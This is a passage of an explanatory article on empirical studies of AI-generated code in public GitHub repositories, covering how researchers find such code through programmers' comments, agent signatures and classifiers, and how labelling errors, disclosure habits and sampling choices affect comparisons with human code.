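# AI-generated code in real software repositories: a large-scale study and what it shows

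## What the study asked and how its versions differ

AI-generated code is source code that a large language model has written in whole or in part. Programmers have used such models since about 2021, first for single lines and later for complete features, and much of this code is now in public software projects alongside human-written code. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), Tianhao Mao and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington and Nanyang Technological University compared the two kinds of code using projects from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Since first posting the paper, they have changed both the pieces of AI code they examine and the human code they compare them with, which changed or reversed several headline results.

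### Repositories, commits and pull requests

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, together with the revision history of each file. A version control system maintains this history, and the most popular one is Git. Git records history as commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a time and a message explaining the change. GitHub's *About Git* compares making a commit to taking a photo. The programmer chooses which changes to include and saves a snapshot, and anyone with a copy of the repository can later recover the project as it stood at that moment.

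Half of the Mao study relies on commits, the records of changes to a program's code. If a programmer corrects an error in how a program counts leap years, the commit shows the old lines, the new lines, the programmer's name and the date. If a colleague rewrites one of those lines six weeks later, a second commit shows that too. Researchers can therefore work out long afterwards, without interviewing anyone, how large a change was, how soon somebody changed the code again and whether it was the same person.

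In many projects, a change is reviewed before it becomes part of the software. The programmer works on a branch (a separate line of development) or in a fork (a personal copy of the repository), then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main project. GitHub's *About pull requests* outlines the stages from proposal through review and revision to merging. Collaborators comment on particular lines, automated tests run, the programmer makes corrections, and a maintainer merges or declines the result. People with write access can often skip this process and commit directly, so a second person may never have read a given line in a public repository.

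Git doesn't record which tool produced the text in a commit. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues note in *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of AI use across 128,018 GitHub projects, that code completion inside an editor leaves no explicit trace. Newer coding agents often add themselves to a commit as co-author, though users can switch that off. Researchers studying AI code in public repositories therefore need some other sign of it. Mao and colleagues used comments in which programmers say that an AI tool wrote or helped write the code.

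### Completion, chat assistants and coding agents

AI coding tools differ in how much of the work a person hands over. With code completion, the tool suggests the rest of a line or function as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. GitHub Copilot and TabNine began this way, and *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) dates this phase to 2021–2023. With a chat assistant, the programmer describes in ordinary language what the code should do and gets back a block of code. Some assistants are built into the editor, but with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, the programmer typically copies the code over by hand.

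A coding agent edits files, runs tests and submits changes by itself. Robbes and colleagues define it as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The program around the model sends it a description of the task. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to search the project, change a file or run a command. The program carries out the request, sometimes after the user approves it, and sends the result back to the model with the rest of the exchange. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete. To add a feature, an agent might look for related code, edit several files, correct its edits in response to compiler errors and rerun the tests while the programmer does something else. Some agents then commit the work or open a pull request.

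*Agentic Education* (2026) describes the programmer's role as changing from driver to reviewer. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* dates the start of the agentic phase to 2024, while Robbes and colleagues say agents emerged as a product category in the first half of 2025. The products have also converged. Copilot has gained an agent mode that edits several files and uses the terminal, and Cursor, which started as an editor with a chat assistant, has become a full agentic environment. A comment that reads "written with Copilot" could therefore refer to a single autocompleted line in 2022 or a change across ten files in 2025.

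Claims about "AI code" can depend on which kind of tool produced it. Someone using code completion approves each fragment as it arrives, while someone who trusts an agent can let it act without approving each step. The size of the contribution also differs. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents are larger than commits by people alone. In the April version of their paper, Mao and colleagues reported that AI-associated commits were smaller, but ChatGPT was one of the dominant tools in their sample. The two findings need not conflict, because a pasted chatbot answer and a feature completed by an agent are different kinds of contribution.

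### Why set exercises are not enough

Most research on AI-generated code has used set exercises. A researcher gives a model a self-contained task, such as writing a function that sorts a list, and then tests the answer or inspects it for weaknesses. The advantages of this method are that the researcher knows who wrote the code, can give the same task to several models and to people, and can repeat the experiment later.

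Testing AI tools on programming exercises leaves out nearly everything that happens to code in a project. Programmers discard much of what the tools offer. Among the earlier studies that Robbes and colleagues review, one at Meta found that programmers accepted 22% of the suggestions from the company's completion tool, and an experiment with Cursor in early 2025 found that participants accepted 44% of its generations. Exercise scores would also count the rejected suggestions, whereas a repository contains mostly code that somebody decided to keep.

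People also alter the AI-generated code they keep. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, followed AI code through Google's own systems and describe single edits that mix model output with human writing. A programmer may take a generated function, rename its variables, delete a third of it and add a check that the model left out. Reviewers then ask for further changes. A tool that inspects code for likely faults may flag a line when the programmer first submits it and find nothing by the time the change goes in, because someone has fixed it. Other problems, such as wasted computing time, may become visible only once the software is running. A test that examines only the model's initial output misses these later edits and problems.

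Researchers have to study real projects to find out whether AI code repeats what a project already contains or needs more upkeep. A standalone function written as an exercise has no neighbouring files to duplicate, and nobody comes back to it three months later to repair it or hand it to a colleague.

Studying code in public repositories adds realism but reduces control, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. If programmers give AI tools the routine parts of a job and keep the delicate parts for themselves, AI code will look simpler than human code whatever the model's abilities. The comparison also leaves out bad output that programmers threw away, which makes the tools look better, and includes clumsy human edits to good output, which make them look worse. Mao and colleagues accept this limit and define their subject as code that people have already selected, edited and built into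 a project. Their results describe the joint product of model and programmer, and are poor evidence of how well a given model writes code on its own.

### The two questions

Mao and colleagues ask how AI-written code differs from human-written code in the same projects, and how its later history differs. To compare the code itself, they measure its length, the complexity and nesting of its logic, its layout and comments, how much of it repeats other code, and how its classes and functions depend on one another. They also use CodeQL, a tool that inspects code without running it, to count security warnings and other likely faults, and they search for passwords and access keys left in the code. To compare the histories, they record the size and time of each commit and what happened over the next 90 days, including how often people changed the code again, how many people did so, and whether any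 of the changes were repairs.

The duplication counts in the April version imply that it compared roughly 20,000 files containing AI code with about 36,000 human files. For the commit analysis, Mao and colleagues matched each AI-associated sample with up to two human controls from the same repository. The security analysis covers C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python, Ruby and TypeScript. With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than whether it is significant.

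### From the April version to the July version

Mao and colleagues first posted the paper on 28 March 2026. They posted a second version on 3 April and a substantially different revision on 1 July. The paper has had more than one title, so the dates are a safer way to tell the versions apart.

In the April version they compared whole files and came to these main conclusions:

- AI-involved files were longer than human files, and their functions contained more statements and deeper nesting. Most of the differences in complexity were small.
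- Human code had more duplication, mainly because more of it repeated code in other files.
- CodeQL gave slightly more warnings per thousand lines for AI code. Security warnings of high and medium severity were more frequent in AI code, and critical ones were slightly rarer.
- AI-associated commits were smaller, with fewer files and fewer changed lines.
- People returned to AI-associated code more often over 30 and 90 days, although the typical piece of code, AI or human, saw no later edits at all.

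Several of the April conclusions did not survive the July revision.

The reason is largely that the April version compared whole files and counted a file as AI-involved if any of its code was AI-written. If a programmer asks ChatGPT for one function and puts it in a file with thirty functions of their own, this comparison attributes all thirty-one to AI. This mixing tends to hide real differences between AI-written and human-written code. It can also create false ones, because the files in which people use and acknowledge AI may have been unusual to begin with. A long file, for example, has more places where a comment acknowledging AI could appear.

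For the July version, Mao and colleagues tried to isolate the function, class or file that each comment appears to describe, and they chose their human controls by stricter rules. Where the two versions disagree, the July result deserves more weight because it comes from code more closely connected to the AI tool. The April figures are still useful for showing which findings depended heavily on the researchers' choices, since some results change when they measure a function instead of a file or compare it with a different human commit.

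### A sample that ends in December 2025

The sample ends on 31 December 2025, and use of these tools has changed a great deal since. Robbes and colleagues date the rapid growth of coding agents on GitHub to March 2025, so the sample includes at most the first ten months of that growth, along with several years of code completion and chat.

Estimates of the share of projects with traces of agents have risen quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put it at between 15 and 19% in mid-October 2025, and Robbes and colleagues put it at 22 to 29% by 21 February 2026. In April they repeated the analysis and added about 12,800 projects that had started after 29 August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that 72% of these new projects had traces of agents, compared with 26% of the older ones.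 Among projects that kept instruction or configuration files for agents, 41% of the new ones had AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among the older ones.

New projects are not a fair sample of all software, because many of those that Robbes and colleagues found are tools for building or running AI agents, and their creators are the people most likely to use such tools. Even so, older projects moved in the same direction within a few months. The Mao study therefore covers AI code from a period when a person more often chose each piece and inserted it, and its results may not apply to projects where agents write most of the commits.

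## Finding AI-written code from programmers' comments

In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) proposed tracing the use of AI tools through programmers' own admissions in commit messages, project documentation and comments (notes in source code that the computer ignores). They found 1,292 such admissions, in only 156 of the more than 250,000 repositories in their curated sample.

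Mao and colleagues search only the comments. A comment appears beside particular lines of code, so it gives some idea of which part the AI tool wrote, whereas a commit message covers everything in the commit. However, this search misses AI code without a comment.

### From 66 phrases to 19,816 files

The July version, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, extends the search used in Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025). Mao and colleagues combined six words (by, with, use, used, using, from) with eleven tool names: ChatGPT, Copilot, Tabnine, CodeWhisperer, Llama, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen and Cursor AI. This gave 66 search phrases, such as "by ChatGPT" and "using Claude". They ran these through GitHub's search interface and applied the earlier study's filter, which drops duplicates, very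 short files, files that credit more than one tool, and formats such as web pages and data tables. This left 44,616 files from 31,726 commits.

Many of these files had nothing to do with AI-written code. GitHub's search matches parts of words, so "use" also turns up inside longer words. A comment such as "print the reply from ChatGPT" contains a search phrase too, but it describes a program that contacts ChatGPT, and a person may have written every line of it. To remove such cases, Mao and colleagues wrote a script with three filters:

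- The first accepts only whole-word matches.
- The second looks for wording such as "generated by", "written by" or "enhanced by", then examines the surrounding words to make sure that the tool produced code and not, for instance, text or images.
- The third removes files whose comments mention the tool only for some other job, such as analysis or communication.

The researchers used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify files that fixed rules could not. They labelled by hand any files that were still uncertain. After the rule step and again after the model step, they read a random sample of 100 accepted files and 100 rejected ones to check how often the decisions were right.

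| Step | Files accepted | Correct among 100 accepted | Correct among 100 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filters | 8,268 | 88 | 95 |
| Language-model classifier | 10,932 | 85 | 93 |
| Hand labelling | 683 | no check reported | no check reported |

The three steps produced 19,883 files in total. Removing duplicates left 19,816 files from 12,749 commits. Two files counted as duplicates only if they had the same repository, path and commit, so the sample can include more than one version of the same file. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the sample, and Python and JavaScript are the most common languages.

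More than half of the files were included because a language model judged a comment to be about AI-written code. If the checks are representative, about 2,600 of the accepted files (13%) contain no acknowledged AI code. Fewer files were wrongly excluded, perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 of the roughly 24,700 rejected.

The second filter's wording also makes the category broader than "code that an AI tool wrote". A programmer who writes "enhanced by ChatGPT" may have written the function first and then asked for improvements. The file is correctly labelled AI-involved, but much of its design may be human.

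### Which code a comment describes

A comment in a 2,000-line file might refer to the whole file or to a single line. To find out which, Mao and colleagues rely on where programmers usually place comments. In *Analyzing Code Comments to Boost Program Comprehension*, Shinyama, Arahori and Gondow (2019) read 1,000 comments from popular Java projects and found that 706 described the code immediately after them, 92 described the code just before, and 74 described the block around them. Nearly all the rest described no code.

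Working out exactly which lines a comment describes is much harder. Mastropaolo, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Summarizing Code Snippets Using Pre-Trained Transformers*, spent 815 hours linking 6,645 Java comments to the lines they describe. In 1,598 cases, those lines had gaps between them. Assuming that a comment covers everything down to the next blank line gave exactly the right lines in 20% of test cases, and a model they trained for the task gave them in 58%.

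Mao and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by working with larger units. They look for functions, for classes and similar declarations, and for whole files, all of which have boundaries that a program can find from the grammar of the language. Their procedure starts by joining neighbouring comment lines into one block. What happens next depends on where the block is:

- If the comment is inside a function, they take the smallest function that encloses it. If it is next to another function or class nested inside that one, they take the nested unit instead.
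- If the comment is at the top of the file, they apply it to everything below. Import statements, constants and other comments may come before it without changing this.
- If the comment is at the bottom of the file, they apply it to everything above.
- If the comment is between functions in the middle of a file, they take the next function.

If a comment could refer to the code unit before or after it, the researchers choose the one after, unless the comment contains a word that refers back, such as "above", "previous" or "earlier". When two comments in a file lead to the same code, they count it once.

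Suppose a shop's software includes this short Python file:

```python
import math

def add_tax(price):
    return math.ceil(price * 1.2)

# Written by ChatGPT
def print_receipt(items):
    for item in items:
        print(item["name"], add_tax(item["price"]))
```

The comment is outside both functions and in the middle of the file, so the procedure assigns it to the next function and adds only `print_receipt` to the AI sample. The April version's method would have counted the whole file as AI-involved. If the comment had read "The function above is by ChatGPT", the procedure would have picked `add_tax` instead.

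The procedure can count too much code as AI-written, depending on where the programmer puts the comment. If the comment is inside `print_receipt`, beside the line that prints each item, the procedure counts the whole function as AI code even if ChatGPT supplied only that line. If the comment is directly above `add_tax`, the procedure treats it as a file header because only an import statement comes before it. It then counts both functions, although the programmer may have meant only `add_tax`.

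This procedure took 9,843 whole files and 42,792 smaller units, mostly functions, from the 19,816 files. Mao and colleagues call all of these "likely AI-generated". There are more than twice as many smaller units as original files, partly because one header comment can bring in every function below it. A misread header can therefore add many wrong items at once, such as thirty in a file with thirty functions, whereas a misread comment inside a function adds only one.

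### How wrong labels change a comparison

To test the procedure, Mao and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen functions and 100 randomly chosen files along with their comments. The comment described the code as AI-generated for 87 of the functions and 98 of the files. This test checks how well they understood the comments, but it can't show whether a comment was true or how much a person had rewritten the code since adding it.

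The 13 wrong functions matter because they dilute the AI group. Imagine that AI-written functions average 30 lines and human-written ones average 20, a true difference of 10 lines. If 13% of the "AI" functions are really human-written and resemble the human controls, the average for the AI group is

0.87 × 30 + 0.13 × 20 = 28.7 lines.

The measured difference is 8.7 lines, which is 13% too small. The same holds for any average. If *e* is the share of mislabelled functions, then

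measured difference = (1 − *e*) × true difference.

With 2% of file-level labels wrong, the loss is only 2%. The April version would have counted a file with one AI function and thirty human ones as AI-involved. For such a file, the loss in the per-function average would be about 97%.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, because their records of who came into contact with a substance are often imperfect. In *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, the European Food Safety Authority warns that such errors usually pull an estimate towards zero when they are unrelated to the outcome, though it notes some exceptions.

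The mislabelled functions may well differ from the human controls, because a search for the names of AI tools also finds programs that contact those tools. Such programs need access keys, which careless programmers leave in the code. Suppose AI-written and human-written code both contain 0.5 exposed keys per thousand lines, but the mislabelled 13% of the AI group contains 2. The AI group would then average about 0.7, and AI tools would appear to make programmers more careless when they had made no difference. The third filter is meant to remove such files, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but the accuracy checks don't show what kind of code was mislabelled.

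If the wrong items resemble the controls, they can shrink a difference but not reverse it, so dilution alone can't explain why some results changed direction between April and July. The new human controls, or something unusual about the files in the April sample, must have contributed.

A check on 100 items is also fairly imprecise. For 87 correct out of 100, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% range for the true accuracy is roughly 79% to 92%, so the measured differences between functions could be 8% to 21% too small. For the file check, the range is about 93% to 99%. With margins this wide, the scores of 88 for the rules and 85 for the language model are no real evidence that the rules were better.

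It's less clear how search errors combine with errors in linking comments to code. Mao and colleagues present the second check as a test of whether the final units are AI-generated. If it is, the 87% for functions already includes both kinds of error. But about 13% of the files entering this stage should have been mistakes, and only 2 of the 100 files in the second check were wrong. This may be because header comments are clearer than others, or because the readers assumed each comment was a genuine admission and judged only which code it covered. In the latter case, the errors multiply, and about 76% of the functions (0.87 × 0.87) are correctly labelled.

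Correcting for 87% accuracy would make the July differences between functions about 15% larger, and correcting for 76% would make them about a third larger, so a small difference would stay small. For example, if AI functions measured 3% longer than human ones, the corrected figure would be at most 4%.

### What programmers say in these comments

Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, searched Python and JavaScript code for comments that mention AI tools. They ran 480 searches, combining 16 tool names with verbs such as "generated", "suggested" and "written". They kept only matches that were in actual comments and that a programmer had added between December 2022 and March 2026, which left 35,361 comments from 12,962 repositories.

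Two people read and classified 500 of the comments with their code. Two language models then classified the rest, and a statistical method merged their answers by estimating how reliable each model was. This process rejected 7,697 comments, or 22%, as false matches. Some AI tools share their names with people, for example, and one comment credited the work to a human called Claude. Mao and colleagues rejected about 55% of the files they started with. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but searching for a verb as well as a tool name probably removes many false matches before classification.

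In most of the remaining comments, programmers say that an AI tool wrote something. Where the task was clear, 72% of comments concerned new code and 16% improvements to existing code. Tests and documentation made up about 5% each, and finding or fixing bugs 1.5%. A typical comment reads "This function was created by Claude AI." Others are more specific; in one, the programmer credits Copilot with all the code for validating input.

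Al Mujahid and colleagues also classified what the tool had contributed. They couldn't tell in 29% of the genuine comments, because a phrase like "Suggested by CoPilot" could refer to a whole function or to the name of a variable. Among the clearer comments, 82% credited the tool with writing or changing code, and about 14% with knowledge or advice. One programmer, for example, chose a method of protecting passwords because ChatGPT had recommended it. Of the 50 comments about advice that they examined more closely, 12 were about choosing an algorithm or data structure, and 8 were about performance or debugging.

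Comments that credit an AI tool with advice are hard to classify in the Mao study. "Method from ChatGPT" above a function may mean that the tool wrote the code or only suggested the idea, and a reader often can't tell which. If the tool only suggested the idea, the function is mostly human-written, and including it would make the AI group look more like the controls.

The percentages are approximate. The two models' labels matched for 67% of the comments on the task, and for only 57% on the tool's contribution. On 100 comments set aside for testing, the merged labels agreed fairly well with those of human readers, scoring 0.70 for task and 0.81 for contribution on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The hand-labelled counts are of little use for refining the percentages, because the five task categories add up to 447 comments, while the stated total is 403.

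To link each comment to its code, Al Mujahid and colleagues found the commit that introduced the comment. From the lines added in that commit, they selected the smallest unit that the comment could plausibly describe. This was a function, class or similar unit in 83% of cases, a short run of lines in 12%, and a whole new file in 4%. Unlike examining the finished file, this method can exclude neighbouring code that existed before the commit. It works less well when a programmer adds an entire project in one commit. The researchers acknowledge that the code they selected may include human-written code or miss some of the AI-written code.

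They then followed each block forward to the first commit that changed any of its lines. They found one for 12,996 blocks, a little over a third, and put the lack of a result for the others down to insufficient commit history. After discarding false matches and very short messages, they used software to group the commit messages by topic, which sorted 8,717 of them:

- 32% described adding or extending features.
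- 17% described reorganising or tidying code.
- 15% described fixing bugs.
- 9% concerned settings, dependencies or merging.
- 8% concerned documentation and 5% concerned tests.
- Most of the rest were too vague to classify, such as "first commit".

Al Mujahid and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted code often needs substantial refinement after it enters a project. Their figures only weakly support this, because the study has no human-written code for comparison, and all code in active projects gets extended, tidied and repaired. A commit message also describes the whole commit, so "fixed login bug" may refer to a fault in other code, even if the commit changed a line of the AI code.

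The comments became much more common over time. About 8% of them date from 2023, 20% from 2024 and 52% from 2025, with another 20% from the first three months of 2026. The share about writing new code stayed close to 74%, with no statistically significant trend, although the study's summary describes a shift away from direct code generation. The share about advice rose by about 0.2 percentage points a month, or some 7 points over the whole period. The shares about testing and improving existing code also rose slightly, while the share about documentation fell.

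Most of the comments come from little-known projects. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and about two thirds of the repositories had none. Only 569 had 50 or more stars.

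## What AI-written code the comment search misses

Mao and colleagues' comment search finds AI-written code only where a programmer chose to label it. Nobody knows how much unlabelled AI code exists, and it may differ from labelled code in ways that affect the results. Other researchers look for marks that agents leave in commits, or train software to recognise AI code. These methods find some of the code that the comment search misses, but they also have gaps.

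### Who labels AI code

Some projects require programmers to credit AI tools in comments. Programmers may also want to warn the next reader about a generated function they don't fully understand, or may credit ChatGPT out of habit, as they would a website. They are unlikely to bother for a one-line completion, and those who expect reviewers to object to AI code have a reason not to mention it.

Some of these reasons relate to the quality of the code. Suppose AI tools wrote 1,000 functions, and 100 of them will need repair within three months. If programmers have doubts about those 100, they might label 10% of them and only 5% of the rest. The labelled sample would then contain 10 functions that need repair and 45 that don't, so the repair rate would appear to be 18% instead of 10%. If careful programmers label more of their code, the two labelling rates might be reversed, and the repair rate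 would appear to be 5%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error depends on the ratio between the two labelling rates. That ratio is unknown for the Mao sample, so the bias could go in either direction.

Some evidence suggests that many people don't disclose their use of AI. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated contributions. They looked for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam" in titles and labels, removed 173 false matches by hand and kept 1,786 pull requests. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of these pull requests and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

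These figures don't give the disclosure rate for AI code in general, because people who submit careless work may also be less open about how they made it. Some contributors may not have used AI, since in 117 cases the only reason the maintainer gave was that the work looked AI-generated. Two projects supplied about 42% of the pull requests, but leaving them out changes the disclosure rate by less than 2.2 percentage points. Contributors who do disclose AI use may mention it only in the pull request, where a search of code comments won't find it.

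### Why ChatGPT, Python and JavaScript dominate

The Mao sample leans towards ChatGPT partly because of how people use it. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer knows which lines came from it, whereas completions soon get mixed in with code the programmer typed. Coding agents often credit themselves in the commit, which makes a comment seem unnecessary. ChatGPT also came out more than two years before most agents, so comments about it had longer to accumulate.

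The search terms narrow the sample further. Every phrase that Mao and colleagues used has an English word before the tool's name, so the search misses comments like "ChatGPT wrote this function" and most comments in other languages. The list of tools omits OpenAI's agent Codex and includes Cursor only as "Cursor AI".

Python and JavaScript are among the most used languages on GitHub, so they would probably lead any large sample. They are also popular with beginners, who may be more willing to say they had help. Mao and colleagues compare each piece of AI code with human code in the same language, so this imbalance doesn't make the comparison unfair, but an overall average mostly describes Python and JavaScript and may hide a different result in C or Ruby.

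### Signatures left by coding agents

Robbes and colleagues search for traces left by agents rather than for comments. They wrote 196 rules for recognising 63 tools. Some rules look for files such as CLAUDE.md, in which programmers leave instructions for an agent. Others look for an agent's account as the author of a commit, a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line in the commit message, or a branch name or pull request label that indicates an agent. If a pull request matches, they count every commit in it by the same author as AI-assisted. This finds commits from agents that mark only the pull request.

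The rules produce few false matches. Pairs of researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests. Among those still available, they found 8 false matches in 397 commits, one in 398 pull requests and none in the files, along with some borderline cases. So a signature is good evidence that an agent took part, but not that it wrote every line.

A missing signature is much less informative, since signatures are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default setting for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in signed commits could therefore come from a software update rather than greater use of AI.

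Robbes and colleagues estimated how many projects their rules miss. Of the 128,018 projects they studied in February 2026, 15,467 had agent files or instructions for Git to ignore such files. Only 61% of these also had commits that the rules identified as AI-assisted. Another 12,951 projects had such commits but no agent files. Together, the two groups make up 28,418 projects, or 22.2% of those studied.

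For a higher estimate, they assumed that the rules also find 61% of the agent users among projects without agent files:

12,951 / 0.61 ≈ 21,220 projects.

This raises the total to 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call the figure a very rough approximation. It may be too high, because an agent file shows only that somebody set up an agent, and some of the projects with files but no signed commits may never have used the agent's work. By the end of May 2026, the range had risen to between 32% and 38%.

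These are shares of projects, and a project counts even if an agent contributed to only one commit in a thousand. Among projects with visible agent files in February, 35% had no recognisable AI commits, and in 19% such commits made up more than a fifth of the total.

### Classifiers trained on code

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. It needs no comment or signature, so it can in principle find AI code that nobody disclosed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) applied one to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

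In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Daniotti and colleagues describe starting with about 4,000 human-written functions, some from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and others from sets of programming exercises. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Each resulting pair of functions did the same job, but a person wrote one and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini wrote the other. The researchers then trained GraphCodeBERT, a model that represents code by its text and by how data moves between variables, to tell the two kinds apart.

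On examples kept out of training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It gives a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one about 96% of the time.

Even a good classifier makes mistakes, so the share of functions it flags isn't the share that AI wrote. Daniotti and colleagues correct for this with the formula

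estimated AI share = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

where *d* is the share of all functions that the classifier flags, *t* is the share of AI functions it flags and *f* is the share of human functions it flags by mistake. If it flags 90% of AI functions, 10% of human functions and 33.2% of the whole collection, the estimate is (0.332 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 29%. (These rates are only an illustration.)

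The correction works only if the error rates are the same in real projects as in the test. If the classifier flags 15% of present-day human functions, the same 33.2% implies an AI share of 24%. Human style may have drifted since 2018, partly because programmers now read a lot of AI code. Daniotti and colleagues included exercise sets from 2022 and 2024 to allow for this, but exercises differ from everyday project code. The AI examples are also a problem because they are unedited output from three OpenAI models. People edit the AI code they keep, and much of it now comes from other companies' models.

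The preprint's estimate for American programmers starts at about zero in 2020 and rises sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is reassuring, because a classifier that merely picked up tidy code would be unlikely to produce jumps at those dates. But the method covers only Python functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, so it misses small AI edits to existing functions and all code outside functions.

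Ready-made detectors can do much worse. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one on eight established projects, including Pandas and Kafka, without any code of known origin to check it against. The share it marked as probably AI-generated fell between 2021 and 2025, while AI tool use was growing rapidly. The more likely explanation is that the detector was responding to something other than AI authorship, though these projects may instead have been unusual.

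### Agent commits without a signature

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise an agent's commits without their signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects and used signatures to label the work of five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They then hid the signatures, trained several classifiers on the commit messages and code changes, and tested them on projects left out of training.

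The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.859, but most of the commits it flagged would be false alarms because only 5.9% of the commits in the test came from agents. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 would be by agents. The classifier would find 29 of these and also flag about 59 commits labelled human, so only a third of the flagged commits would be by agents. Some of the commits labelled human may be agent commits made with the signature switched off, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

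Most of the signal came from commit message length. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits. The best AUC using only the code changes was 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits with messages and changes of similar size, their main classifier scored 0.543 for Claude Code, little better than guessing.

A classifier that relies on such habits does worse on agents missing from its training data. When Claude Code was left out of training, the method that had scored 0.859 scored 0.524 on Claude Code's commits. A classifier trained on commits from June 2025 scored 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The score dipped when fewer of Copilot's commits contained its standard message templates.

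Daniotti and colleagues' classifier scored much higher, but they tested it on raw model output. A signed commit may contain code that a person has revised, so the higher score doesn't show that their classifier would do better here. The classifiers in the Horikawa study can help a maintainer decide which commits to look at first, but they are too inaccurate to build a sample of AI code for a study like Mao's. Authoring logs would avoid the guesswork because they record which characters came from an AI tool as someone writes the code, but public repositories don't contain them.

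### Why estimates of the AI share differ

Published figures for AI's share of code range from under 1% to over 90%. The lowest comes from *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the technology research firm RedMonk. It examines about 24,000 commits made to 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026 and counts those with an agent as author or an AI tool as declared co-author. In a wider count of 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used software packages, the share of commits with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The highest figure comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

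| Figure | What it measures | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Marked commits in 15 projects, first half of 2026 | Under 1% | Floor |
| Wider count | Marked commits in 5,682 repositories, July 2026 | 5.32% | Floor |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Signed commits by five agents, June 2025 to August 2026 | About 6% | Floor |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of agents, February 2026 | 22.2% to 28.7% | Floor and rough estimate |
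| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US developers | 29% | Estimate |
| Anthropic | The company's own code contributions, September 2026 | Over 90% | Company's own figure |

Apart from a few false matches, the comment search gives a minimum, or floor, for the true share, because it leaves out everyone who used AI without leaving a marker. An estimate that includes this unmarked use could be too high or too low.

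The choice of projects explains most of the gap between the two lowest figures. RedMonk's analyst favoured projects written in C, an older language common in basic system software. When the wider count's author applied RedMonk's narrower rules to the larger group of repositories, the share for the first half of 2026 was still 3.57%. Including more kinds of marker raised it only to 4.13%.

The 29% for Python functions is higher mainly because it includes completions and pasted chatbot answers, which leave no signature. The preprint's data end in December 2024, before most agents were in wide use, so a count of agent signatures would have found almost none of this code. The figures also use different units. Agents tend to make larger commits than people, so their share of lines may be well above their share of commits. Anthropic's figure comes from a company whose staff build the tool and have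 strong reasons to use it, so it's a poor guide to public software.

None of these percentages measures what fraction of AI code the comment search finds. That would require counting the AI code in the same repositories over the same period with a more complete method.

### Code that maintainers turned away

All the methods that examine finished repositories can also miss the worst AI code, which may never be merged. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%) in the study by Raskin and colleagues. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. Common complaints included changes that made no sense, fixes that didn't solve the problem and work that duplicated an earlier pull request. In 439 cases, maintainers gave no reason.

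How much the loss of this material makes AI code look better depends on how often maintainers also reject human work. Raskin and colleagues can't make that comparison because they looked only at pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Their count is also a minimum, because many maintainers close such pull requests without calling them slop.

This kind of rejection probably had little effect on the Mao sample, which ends in December 2025. More than half of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found date from May to July 2026, and few date from before October 2025. A sample collected now would miss much more.

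Review also filters out less code in small projects. Many of the little-known repositories in the Al Mujahid study probably have only one active programmer, so the person who asked the AI tool to write the code may have been the only one who decided whether it was good enough.

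## Choosing human code to compare with, and measuring the difference

An average of 30 lines per AI-written function would mean little without the same measurement for human-written functions. The choice of human code can also determine the result. For example, comparing ChatGPT's code in a student's website with human code in an operating system would mostly show how websites differ from operating systems.

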